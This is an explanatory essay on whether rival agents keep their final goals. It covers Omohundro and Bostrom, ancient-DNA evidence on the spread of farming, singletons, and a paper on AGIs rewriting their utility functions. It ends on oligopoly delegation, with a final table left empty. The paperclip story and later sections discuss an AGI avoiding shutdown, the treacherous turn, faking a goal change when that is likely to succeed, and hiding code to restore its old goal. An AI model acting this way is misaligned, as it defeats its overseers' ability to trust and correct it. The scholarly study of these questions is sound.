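# Competition among rival agents as a threat to their goals, and whether world control removes it

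## Why agents keep their goals, and how rivals can interfere

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that picks its actions according to how well they serve some goal. People and chess programs are agents, and many writers also count companies and states. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. If a chess robot seeks faster hardware only because it helps the robot win games, winning is its final goal and the hardware is a means.

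An agent usually has a reason to keep its final goal, because a future self that wanted something else would no longer work for what the agent wants now. This reason, called goal preservation, is fairly easy to see for an agent on its own but less clear among rivals. An agent with rivals may have to change its goal to survive, hand power to someone more ruthless, or keep its goal while others take everything it needs to pursue it. Some theorists think a single power in control of the world could end this kind of pressure.

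### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument well known. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), he predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One such drive is to protect the system's utility function, which scores every possible outcome by how desirable it is.

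The argument starts with programs that can rewrite themselves. A better search algorithm helps such a program with everything it does afterwards, but a mistake that changes its goal does lasting damage, as measured by its current goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent would then work against what it used to care about, which is worse than neglecting it.

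The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more compact form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls it goal-content integrity. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The agent expects to act in the future, and expects those actions to serve whatever final goal it has by then.
2. It considers swapping its present final goal for another.
3. To decide, it compares the future with the swap and the future without it. The only standard it has for the comparison is its present goal.
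4. By that standard, a future self that still works for the present goal is normally better than one that works for something else.
5. So the agent rejects the swap, and has a reason to stop anyone else from making it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which holds if the future self would face the same options, with the same information, whichever utility function it had. In what follows, U is the present utility function and V is the proposed replacement. Under that condition, a U-maximiser could do anything a V-maximiser would do, and would do it unless something else scored higher on U. The expected value of U is therefore at least as high if the agent keeps U as it is if the agent switches to V.

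The inequality depends on the assumption that the agent's two possible future selves have the same options. They may not if other agents can see what the agent wants and treat it differently as a result. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions to goal preservation, and several of them involve other agents responding to an agent's goals in this way. These exceptions seem unusual for an agent on its own but may be quite common for one with rivals.

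The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. The argument also doesn't require the agent itself to survive. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy, so long as something with the same goal carries on. Even an agent with an absurd goal has reason to keep it. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and a very intelligent agent with that goal would have the same reason to keep it as another agent has to keep a nobler one.

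It is unclear how many real agents reason this way. Omohundro later wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that the drives apply to any system trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria. That seems too broad, because bacteria do not compare futures, though evolution may give them behaviour that looks similar. People fit the pattern only partly. Bostrom observes that they often seem happy to let their values drift, and that someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake without doing so yet. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do it.

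### What the argument leaves out

The five steps show that an agent has a motive to protect its goal, but not that it has the means to do so. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot that resists when someone tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Whether the robot succeeds depends on who controls the power supply. Predicting what will happen to an agent's goal therefore requires a further premise about the agent's strength.

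In Omohundro's original account, rivals can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. An agent with circular preferences might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles and use up its resources, and a competitor who noticed could profit. Omohundro concludes that markets and natural selection both push agents towards consistent preferences. That may well be right, but consistency is compatible with almost any goal. An agent that consistently wants to burn books is no easier to exploit than one that consistently wants to preserve them. So this kind of competition can make an agent's preferences more consistent without favouring the goal it started with.

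Bostrom's 2012 paper concentrates on a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He acknowledges that where other powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

### Three ways for a goal to lose out

Suppose the chess robot has competitors. Its goal can lose its hold on the future in three ways.

In a *goal change*, the robot's final goal becomes something else. The robot may choose this, someone may force it, or it may happen by accident, through a bug in an upgrade.

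A chess-playing robot may pass its money, computers or power to decide to a later agent, such as a copy, a hired delegate or a newly built program. If that successor wants something different, the robot's goal of playing chess will suffer even if the robot itself stays committed to it. Omohundro expects that systems may well make copies and proxies as insurance, but will usually want to preserve themselves too, because they are surer of their own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's.

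*Loss of resources.* The robot keeps its goal of winning at chess and delegates nothing, but rivals end up with the electricity, hardware and money, so it can no longer do much to achieve that goal.

An agent can choose to change its goal or choose a successor, and it may do so even for the sake of its present goal if every alternative looks worse. In contrast, an agent can lose resources without deciding anything, and without anyone else intending the loss. This can happen through selection, in which some goals become more common or powerful because the agents that hold them grow or survive better than agents with other goals.

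Selection can act on agents' goals only if three conditions hold. The goals must vary between agents. They must be inherited, in the sense that whoever holds resources later tends to have the same goals as the agents those resources came from. And they must affect how fast agents grow or how likely they are to survive. Natural selection among organisms works under the same conditions, with genes in place of goals.

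Suppose half the wealth in an economy belongs to agents who spend a little each year on music, and whose wealth grows by 2 percent a year. The other half belongs to agents who reinvest everything and grow by 3 percent. After a century the reinvestors own about 73 percent of the total, and after five centuries more than 99 percent. Every agent has kept its goal throughout, as the argument for goal preservation predicts. This contributed to the gap, which would have been smaller if the reinvestors had come to love music too. The music lovers are also far richer than they were at the start, so whether they have lost anything depends on what they want. Absolute wealth may be enough for concerts, but their share of wealth matters if they want land or political influence, which are limited.

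### The spread of farming

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers, who gradually had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change if they could have. The writer Jared Diamond once called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

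Assadi presents this as a plausible reading of the evidence, which researchers can now examine more closely using ancient DNA. Where farmers moved in, later skeletons carry the newcomers' ancestry, whereas where locals learned to farm, diet and tools change but ancestry stays much the same. The review *The genomic footprints of migration* explains that this method can miss migrants who resembled the locals genetically or who left no children.

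#### Where farmers replaced foragers

In most of Europe, incoming farmers largely replaced the local foragers. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, asked how often foragers could have learned to farm, given the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. In their simpler model, farmers start at one end of a 3,000-kilometre strip, and foragers occupy the rest at a twentieth of the farmers' density. Both groups move around and multiply up to a limit set by the land, and foragers sometimes learn to farm. A second model simulates individuals who move across a map, mate, compete for food and die.

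The researchers found that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any given year, and that the two groups hardly ever had children together. In the simpler model, even a modest learning rate of 0.1 per generation brings farmer ancestry below half, while real Neolithic Europeans had more than 75 percent. The researchers could infer very little about how much learning went on from the speed of the advance, which was about a kilometre a year.

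The simulation also models selection. Some people farm and others forage, children adopt their parents' way of life, and farmland supports more people than foraging land. Farming takes over the map even though no simulated person compares the two ways of life.

Farmers did not completely replace foragers. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) reports that the forager share of Neolithic ancestry was around 20 percent and that it grew over time while farming communities absorbed the remaining foragers.

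#### Where foragers took up farming

Elsewhere, local foragers took up farming and stayed. LaPolice and colleagues note that this happened in Anatolia, the source of Europe's farmers. *Local agricultural transition, crisis and migration in the Southern Andes* reports that 46 ancient genomes from Argentina's Uspallata Valley, on the southern edge of Andean farming, link the first farmers there to the foragers before them. Migrants arrived only after farming had intensified. Crops and herds can also spread without the people who first raised them. 刘 (2026), in *古DNA研究揭示甘肃史前人群的遗传历史与社会结构*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes 149 genomes from Gansu in north-west China, dating from about 4,700 to 3,000 years ago. People there had adopted wheat, cattle, sheep and bronze-working from further west, but the geneticists found no western ancestry.

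Adopting the new food did not always save a population. On a high plateau near Bogotá, a single forager lineage lasted for more than five thousand years. In *Subsistence transition preceded population turnover in the eastern Colombian Andes*, Sirak, Delgado and colleagues (2026) identified two people from around 2,800 years ago who had entirely forager ancestry and were already eating maize. About six centuries later, migrants with very different ancestry displaced the old population. Two people are weak evidence of how common maize had become, and nothing indicates that the foragers adopted it in response to rivals. Still, the order of events is a reason not to assume that populations that adapt will survive.

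#### Where foragers held on

In the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse, people with about half forager ancestry persisted some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied 112 individuals from the region. All 43 early and middle Neolithic men in the sample carried male lineages typical of foragers, while most of the maternal lineages came from farmers. Most likely, farmer women joined forager communities and brought their knowledge with them. The communities did some farming but kept hunting and fishing, probably because the early farmers' methods worked poorly in the wet landscape. Their distinct ancestry lasted until about 2500 BCE, when a new population associated with Bell Beaker pottery accounted for 82 to 87 percent of the region's ancestry.

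Something similar happened in the eastern Maghreb, in present-day Tunisia and north-eastern Algeria. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) found that people there kept mostly local ancestry and herded sheep, goats and cattle, but did not grow crops until much later. The study sampled only nine individuals. The researchers suggest that local populations were fairly large and resilient, that fewer farmers arrived, and that the land may have been less suitable for crops.

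Farming came late to Scandinavia and the lands around the Baltic, and some communities there that had adopted it went back to hunting, gathering and fishing. Ancient Herald's *6,000-year-old hunter-gatherer met Denmark's first farmers* (2026) describes a Danish forager who died on the island of Sejerø around 3800 BCE, about a century after farming had reached nearby Zealand. His ancestry was entirely local, but from his teens he ate food from the land, which the researchers think probably came from farmers.

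The genetic evidence best supports Assadi's account in continental Europe, where farming spread mainly through population growth and migration. The support is weaker where locals took up farming, because DNA evidence cannot show whether they did so willingly or under pressure. The cases where foraging persisted fit the conditions for selection fairly well. Farming gave less of an advantage on marsh and dry land, so the gap in success was smaller and foragers could more easily continue.

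### A way of life is not a final goal

None of this shows that anyone's final goals changed. A forager who starts planting barley may still want what she wanted before, perhaps to feed her children, live near her relatives and keep on good terms with the spirits. Farming would then be a new means to the same ends, which goal preservation allows. A community could also keep hunting for centuries while its deepest values changed. Bones and genomes are evidence of what people ate and who their ancestors were, but they don't reliably indicate what people ultimately cared about.

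Replacement removes particular people, along with any goals only they had, but the farmers who took their place may have wanted much the same things. The spread of farming illustrates how a practice can take over most of the inhabited world because its practitioners multiply faster, without anyone deciding that it should. Applying this to goals requires two more assumptions, that the goals differ and that the difference affects growth. These are mostly guesswork for human farmers and foragers, but could be easier to check for artificial agents, at least where designers set the goals.

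### Multipolar worlds and world control

Stone Age people could not have agreed on a worldwide policy about agriculture. They lived in what theorists would now call a multipolar world, where there are several powerful agents (here, communities) and none can impose its will on all the others. An agent in such a world that turns down a competitive advantage cannot make all the others turn it down too.

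The opposite condition is world control, in which one decision-maker can stop any rival on Earth from overturning its choices. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls such a decision-maker a singleton. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's definition is somewhat stricter than world control as defined here, since a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

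A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that stays out of sight and enforces a few background rules. Bostrom also includes a moral code, provided that it spreads everywhere, its followers enforce it on one another, and it is detailed enough to coordinate what they do. A singleton may contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does.

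Bostrom argues that a singleton could steer a population away from bad evolutionary paths by deliberately changing what counts as success. In the music example, it could do this with a tax on reinvestment that cancelled the one-point difference in growth. Goals would still vary and wealth would still pass to like-minded holders, but no goal would gain on another. Assadi agrees that a world government could in principle stop competitive pressure, and names strong multilateral coordination and strong defensive advantage as alternatives.

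But world control mainly protects the controller's choices. Other agents living under it may still have to change their goals or may lose their resources. So wherever rivals put pressure on an agent, we can ask whether the agent changes its goal, hands power to a successor with a different goal, or keeps its goal, with or without the resources to pursue it. We can also ask whether a single world power would have prevented that outcome.

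## A paperclip maximiser that rewrites its goal to survive

The argument for goal preservation can fail when other agents see an agent's goal and respond to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what human minds can do, would then often have reason to rewrite its final goal. They think it might give up almost all of that goal if competition were severe enough.

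### Earlier exceptions to goal preservation

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro listed three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored utility function, for instance by rewarding every moment at which that function has the value zero. Or the function might take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thought both cases unlikely to matter much. He found the third more interesting, and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict could add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the change to its opponent. Revenge uses up resources, so an agent might not retaliate after an attack unless it wanted revenge for its own sake. An opponent who knows that the agent does want it may decide not to attack.

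Omohundro later added some cases in which the agent is weak. A system that has become very poor might take a marketer's money in return for adopting a goal that promotes the marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather accept a new goal that keeps part of the old one than be destroyed. A criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation", with law-abiding terms added to its utility function, to stay out of prison. Poverty, defeat and punishment are fairly ordinary among rivals, though Omohundro calls the situations in which a system would want to change its goal "rare and artificial", which may be true of a chess robot with no competitors.

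Bostrom describes two exceptions that involve other agents. The first is social signalling. Potential partners may refuse a good deal because they do not trust an agent to keep its side, so the agent might make honouring its past commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. The second is social preferences. Others may care what an agent wants, and the agent may change its goal to please or frustrate them.

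Economists had already applied similar reasoning to people. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can embarrass a liar by exposing the lie, but that people who need others' trust gain a lot from being known to blush. In Frank's model, people acquire tastes that commit them to actions they will later find unattractive.

### The story of the paperclip maximiser

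Miller and colleagues open with a story in which programmers build an AGI of less than human intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It finds a way to make itself smarter. The programmers notice and worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips, but they also want the fame and money of owning the first human-level AGI. So they ask the machine what it can do to reassure them.

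The AGI considers promising to look after the programmers. But it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers can probably work this out. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

People other than the programmers have reason to fear the AGI too, so it splits its goal equally between paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity. The programmers then read about the "treacherous turn", in which an AGI pretends to care about people until it is too strong for them to stop, so the AGI rewrites its code to make its goal easier for humans to read. Later it gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail, and makes sure potential blackmailers know.

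Eventually the AGI becomes powerful enough to impose its will on humanity. With its original goal, it would now have turned everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It worries that its past self may have hidden a mechanism that will restore that goal, and it uses a lot of computing power looking for one. It even considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too small to justify it.

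The AGI then spreads through nearby galaxies and meets other powerful agents, first a few, then thousands. They form coalitions, suspect their partners and compete for limited resources until all are barely surviving. Each can gain a slight advantage by replacing a little more of its original goal with one that better influences the others. Eventually all the survivors want nearly the same thing, and paperclips carry only a small weight in the AGI's utility function.

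That small weight still produces a great many paperclips. In the story, the resources the AGI devotes to paperclips could have given trillions of humans long and happy lives. Most of the other agents have also adopted a little concern for paperclips and for human welfare, as part of establishing trust. Whether the original goal has lost therefore depends on whether its holder cares about the total number of paperclips, as the paperclip maximiser did, or about their share of the universe.

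### When a change of goal pays

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. The AGI expects to do better, by the standard of its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They regard condition 1 as probably necessary and sufficient, but expect it to hold only where the other two do.

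Miller and colleagues argue that Condition 1 is possible because a paperclip maximiser's best behaviour may include changing its goal. They are responding to the objection that the maximiser could adopt any useful behaviour and still keep its goal. In their example, a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions threatens to shoot an agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts a different goal. No behaviour will satisfy the villain while the agent keeps its old goal.

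As an illustration, let *p* be the chance that an agent keeps its resources if it keeps its old goal. Let *q* be the chance that it keeps them with a new goal, and *s* the share of them that the new goal would still give to the old end. By the standard of the old goal, refusing the change is worth *p* and accepting it is worth *q* × *s*. The change pays if

*q* × *s* > *p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.3. Accepting is then worth 0.24 and refusing 0.10, so the agent should give up 70 percent of its goal. It should accept any share above 12.5 percent, which is *p* divided by *q*. Omohundro's defeated military system has a *p* close to zero, so it should accept almost any share.

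Small sacrifices also add up. If an agent changes its goal 44 times and each change leaves the original goal with 90 percent of its previous share, less than 1 percent remains. Each change may still be worth making. For example, a change that raises the agent's chance of surviving a threat from 80 to 90 percent would pass the test, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, which is more than 0.8.

An unchallenged power has a *p* of 1. Its *q* cannot exceed 1, and any sacrifice brings *s* below 1, so no sacrifice is worthwhile.

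The test is crude because it treats twice the resources as twice as good and assumes that nobody else will make paperclips if the agent loses everything. It also applies to only one decision at a time, and several decisions that each pass can together defeat the agent's original goal. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies, and each adopts a goal that gives half weight to both objects. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. Under their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks from a three-way alliance outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. After two voluntary changes, the former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips.

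The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself at the first change by adding a clause forbidding any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. Miller and colleagues think an AGI might do this every time, so that it would make only changes that are acceptable under all of its past goals. But an ally who wants a lasting commitment to thumbtacks will trust the agent less if its older goals can still block changes.

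### Promises, threats and blackmail

The rest of the case for changing goals comes from a series of small games. In the simplest, Alice can be nice or mean to the AGI. The AGI would gladly promise her a reward for being nice, but once she has been nice, it has no reason to hand it over. Alice foresees this and is mean. A threat to punish her fails in the same way, because punishment uses up resources and achieves nothing once she has acted. If the AGI visibly gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, both the promise and the threat would become believable.

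Where such changes are possible, refusing to make one looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare making the change to casting a spell that forces you to tell the truth on a first date or at a criminal trial, and that everyone recognises. If you could cast the spell and didn't, people would trust you less than if it did not exist.

The best goal to adopt for bargaining is less clear. When two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree, an agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But two such agents will both leave with nothing. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody should be confident about how an AGI would alter its goal for negotiations.

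An AGI could similarly deter blackmail by publicly making itself hate giving in, but it would then need a definition that separates blackmail from ordinary trade. Miller and colleagues note that a barista also refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An AGI could also face "Pascal's mugging", in which someone threatens a loss so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems to justify giving in. It could protect itself by ceasing to care about such tiny probabilities.

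One of their suggestions seems less convincing. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal. This works only if the enemies can read the new goal but cannot guess why the agent adopted it.

The castle game is meant to show that an agent should not always make itself honest. The AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, its statements carry no information and the attacker always raids. If it cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI loses it half the time. If raids do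 little damage, the AGI is therefore better off if everyone knows it can lie.

A reader objected to this in a comment on *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (Häggström, 2020), a blog post announcing the paper. The reader suggested that an honest AGI could use a public random number generator to decide when to keep quiet about a strong castle. This seems right. Suppose it keeps quiet about half of its strong castles. A quarter of the time it announces strength and the attacker leaves. The rest of the time it is silent, and the castle is weak in two cases out of three. If that leaves enough doubt for the attacker to raid the castle rather than destroy it, the honest AGI never loses the castle and does better than the liar. To do this, the AGI must be able to commit itself to silence, which doesn't require a preference for lying.

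### Would a contract, a bond or a reputation do instead?

The castle game raises a doubt about several of the other games. Those games show that an agent gains from being able to commit itself, but changing a final goal is only one way to do that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between powerful actors, lists credible commitment and self-modification as separate abilities that machine intelligence may change.

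The AGI could often post a bond instead of changing its goal. If it would save 20 units of resources by cheating Alice, it can deposit 30 with someone who will give them to her if it cheats. Keeping its word then leaves it with more resources for making paperclips. A contract that a court will enforce works in the same way. In the earlier illustration, if such an arrangement gave the agent a 60 percent chance of keeping its resources and used up a tenth of them, it would be worth 0.54, compared with 0.24 for changing the goal. An agent could also keep its own goal and hire a delegate whose goal is more useful in the conflict.

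Contracts and bonds, though, need someone strong enough to enforce them against the AGI. Neither the programmers in the story nor the warring agents in space have such an enforcer.

Reputation can hold an agent to its word without a court, provided the agent cares about future dealings. Miller and colleagues accept that this makes goal change less valuable, but they doubt that reputation is always enough, because an agent may gain a great deal from a single betrayal. They also argue that reputation restrains an AGI less if it can rewrite itself. An AGI that had publicly broken its word could win back trust by changing its goal, so it would have less to lose by cheating. But if others cannot reliably check the new goal, the change will not restore trust, and a good reputation keeps its value.

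An agent might also act as if it had a different goal without adopting it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt an altruistic goal, but could get an equivalent outcome by choosing, at each moment, as an agent with that goal would. Acting this way might also help an agent keep promises if it considers which policy is best to have, rather than which act is best now. Miller and colleagues mention the dispute over which decision theory a fully rational agent would use, and say that it probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but they leave it aside. The dispute matters quite a lot here because an AGI that can be relied on to keep promises for the sake of paperclips has little need to change its goal.

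Even where the goal must change, the change can be small. Suppose the most an AGI could ever gain by betraying Alice is worth a thousand paperclips to it. If it disliked betraying her as much as losing 1,001 paperclips, that would be enough to stop it. It would never betray her, so it would never suffer the penalty, and it could use all its resources for paperclips except those needed to keep its promises. In the terms of the test, *s* stays close to 1. Bostrom's example of a final goal to honour past commitments is a small change of this kind. The programmers in the story also want the AGI to care about them in situations that no promise covers.

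### Must rivals be able to see the goal?

The paper's argument relies heavily on condition 3, since a change that nobody can detect will not improve how anybody treats the agent. Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs could show one another their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only the utility function. They also expect an agent's actions to reveal its goals. An AGI spread over light years would need copies of its code in many places, which would make it harder to act consistently enough to hide its goals.

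The reader who commented on Häggström's post also suggested studying the question with evolutionary game theory. Economists have done this for decades, though in their models it is usually selection that changes the mix of preferences. Selection usually favours something other than plain self-interest when individuals meet at random and can see each other's preferences, but it usually favours self-interest when preferences are private. These results support the idea that visibility matters.

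Partly observable preferences may be seen clearly but rarely, or often but unclearly. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is the single best response to what the others do, can become unstable if players sometimes see their opponent's preferences perfectly, even if this happens very rarely. *A note on evolution of preferences* builds on this result and proves that every strict Nash equilibrium is stable if what players see is almost uninformative, however often they see it. An occasional clear look at a rival's code could therefore matter more than constant observation of ambiguous behaviour.

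### Can an agent fake the change, or reverse it?

If everyone believed it, a fake change would serve the agent's old goal better than a real one, because others would treat the agent the same way and it would keep its whole goal. In the story, the AGI considers faking the change but thinks the programmers are too likely to catch it.

In the illustration, suppose that rivals believe a fake with probability *f*, and that an agent they catch loses everything. Faking is worth *f* × *q*, and a real change is worth *q* × *s*, so faking is better whenever *f* is greater than *s*, the share of its goal that the agent would keep. An agent that would have to give up 70 percent of its goal should fake if it has more than a 30 percent chance of success. If it would have to give up 99 percent, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. Others therefore have more reason to suspect an agent the more it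 claims to have sacrificed, which counts against the prediction that agents under extreme competition will win trust by giving up nearly everything.

Miller and colleagues expect rivals to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and many kinds of AGI to choose goals that others can easily verify. A change can also be genuine but temporary. An AGI might hide a virus near its own code to restore the old goal later. Once its goal had changed, the AGI would not want the old one back, so it would have to search for the virus, as the AGI in the story does. Goal change is less attractive because the search uses resources and because other agents fear the search might fail.

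### One dominant agent, a few rivals, or thousands

Miller and colleagues apply this reasoning to three environments to challenge the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. They divide it into a strong version, in which this is true in every environment, and a weak version, in which each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in at least one environment. They reject only the strong version. They argue that a smarter AGI would understand more game theory and so choose different changes to its goal, which would make the goal depend on its intelligence.

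An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent need not worry about how others treat it, so it can keep any goal it likes. This is the case in which *p* is 1. Miller and colleagues add that even an AGI that dominates the solar system might expect to meet its equals elsewhere one day, and might consider what they would conclude from its behaviour when deciding how to treat life on Earth.

They expect an AGI to make some changes to its goal when it faces a few agents powerful enough to matter. This seems plausible but not inevitable, because the AGI may do well enough by cooperating while keeping its goal. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might be able to threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. A lower chance of success gives them less motive to fight, and Shulman thinks their choice depends mainly on how much they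 expect to gain from cooperating compared with fighting.

The last environment is "hyper-competitive". Many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and they do not coordinate to limit the competition. Any AGI that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI in this environment to give up almost all of its original goal.

### Do all the survivors end up with one goal?

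The argument for this prediction is a sketch of a game. Every day each AGI meets another at random and they play something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating although both would do better if neither did. They can reliably cooperate only by signalling through their utility functions that they intend to. Let *w* be the weight an AGI puts on influencing others in this way, with the rest going to its other goals. Miller and colleagues assume that a higher *w* always brings more resources. If many of the AGIs can barely survive, each has to set its *w* a little higher than the others do, and *w* approaches 1.

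They compare this to a puzzle that one of them sets for game theory students. A starving city asks for help from Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. He destroys the remaining food and offers to free 70 percent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone who is unwilling to die ends up mutilated almost to death. The same number would have survived if everyone had agreed to do no more than scratch themselves.

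The conclusion follows fairly easily from the assumption that more weight always brings more resources, but Miller and colleagues do not derive that assumption. They support it with an example in which you choose Cindy over Bill as an ally because loyalty to friends makes up 51 percent of her utility function and 50 percent of his. But if both already care enough never to betray you, the extra percentage point makes no difference to what either of them does, so there is no reason for *w* to keep rising once trust is complete.

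Even if every AGI gave up most of its goal, they might not all end up with the same one, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Different goals might be best near a black hole and in the space between galaxies, although a single master goal could specify which to adopt where. The best goal may also depend on what other agents want. Suppose that aggressive and passive agents compete for prizes worth 4. An aggressive agent takes the whole prize from a passive one, two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 3 each on average. The two types do equally well when 40 percent of the population is aggressive. Below that level aggressive agents do better, and above it passive agents do, so both types survive.

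They also expect the weight on paperclips never to reach zero, because the AGI will probably have protected it with a clause. This is in tension with their definition of the competition, in which any AGI slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. An AGI that still uses some of its resources for paperclips should die too. Paperclips can survive only if the competition is a little less extreme than the definition requires, or if the clause does not make the AGI less competitive.

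Miller and colleagues' January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, predicted without qualification that an AGI in a hyper-competitive environment would abandon almost its entire goal. The version published that December adds "under certain plausible conditions" and stresses that convergence on a single goal is only a possibility. It also points out that AGIs with similar goals may find it easier to cooperate, at least if they want the same outcome rather than each wanting its own survival. They could then limit the competition that was making their goals similar.

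The published version also adds a section on "conservation of preferences". When a paperclip maximiser and another AGI exchange parts of their goals, the maximiser puts less weight on paperclips, but the other AGI puts more. If they have equal resources and each devotes half to the other's goal, the total devoted to paperclips stays the same. An AGI gets no such compensation if it makes concessions to a rival that offers nothing in return.

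Formal work on how agents choose partners gives the prediction limited support. In the model of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), selection can favour two classes of preferences that combine self-interest with concern for the total payoff, rather than either concern alone, because they make cooperation work while protecting their holders from exploitation. When agents cannot fully observe each other's preferences, only the class that combines concern for the total payoff with parochialism keeps its advantage. Parochialism is a kind of selfishness on behalf of one's own group, and it encourages similar agents to seek each other out. Competition for allies can therefore narrow the range of successful goals considerably, but the winners in this model are good partners to their own kind rather than agents that want only to survive.

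## Owners who hire more aggressive managers

An agent that would gain from having a different goal can sometimes keep its own and put someone who already has that goal in charge of dealing with its rivals. Economists call this strategic delegation, and they have mostly studied it in firms, where owners want profit but managers decide how much to produce or what to charge. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that sending a delegate with irreversible instructions to play a certain strategy commits the sender to that strategy.

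The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that, whatever the rival does, an owner may do better with a manager who does not simply maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, worked out which instructions competing owners would choose.

### Two firms that choose how much to produce

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If one firm produces *q* and the other produces *r*, the first earns

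(90 − *q* − *r*) × *q*.

Both choose their outputs at the same time. An owner who decides alone does best by producing (90 − *r*)/2. If both owners do this, each produces 30. The price is 40, each unit brings in 30 more than it costs, and each owner earns 900.

Now A's owner hires a manager and instructs them to act as if each unit cost −8, meaning the firm was paid 8 to make it. The manager maximises (108 − *q* − *r*) × *q* by producing (108 − *r*)/2, nine units more than the owner would produce for the same *r*. B's owner knows this and still produces (90 − *q*)/2. Both equations hold only when A produces 42 and B produces 24. The price falls to 34, leaving a profit of 24 per unit, so A's owner earns 42 × 24 = 1,008 and B's owner earns 24 × 24 = 576.

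If B's owner hires the same kind of manager, each firm produces 36 and the price falls to 28. Each unit now sells for only 18 more than it costs to make, so each owner earns 648.

| Who hires an aggressive manager | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
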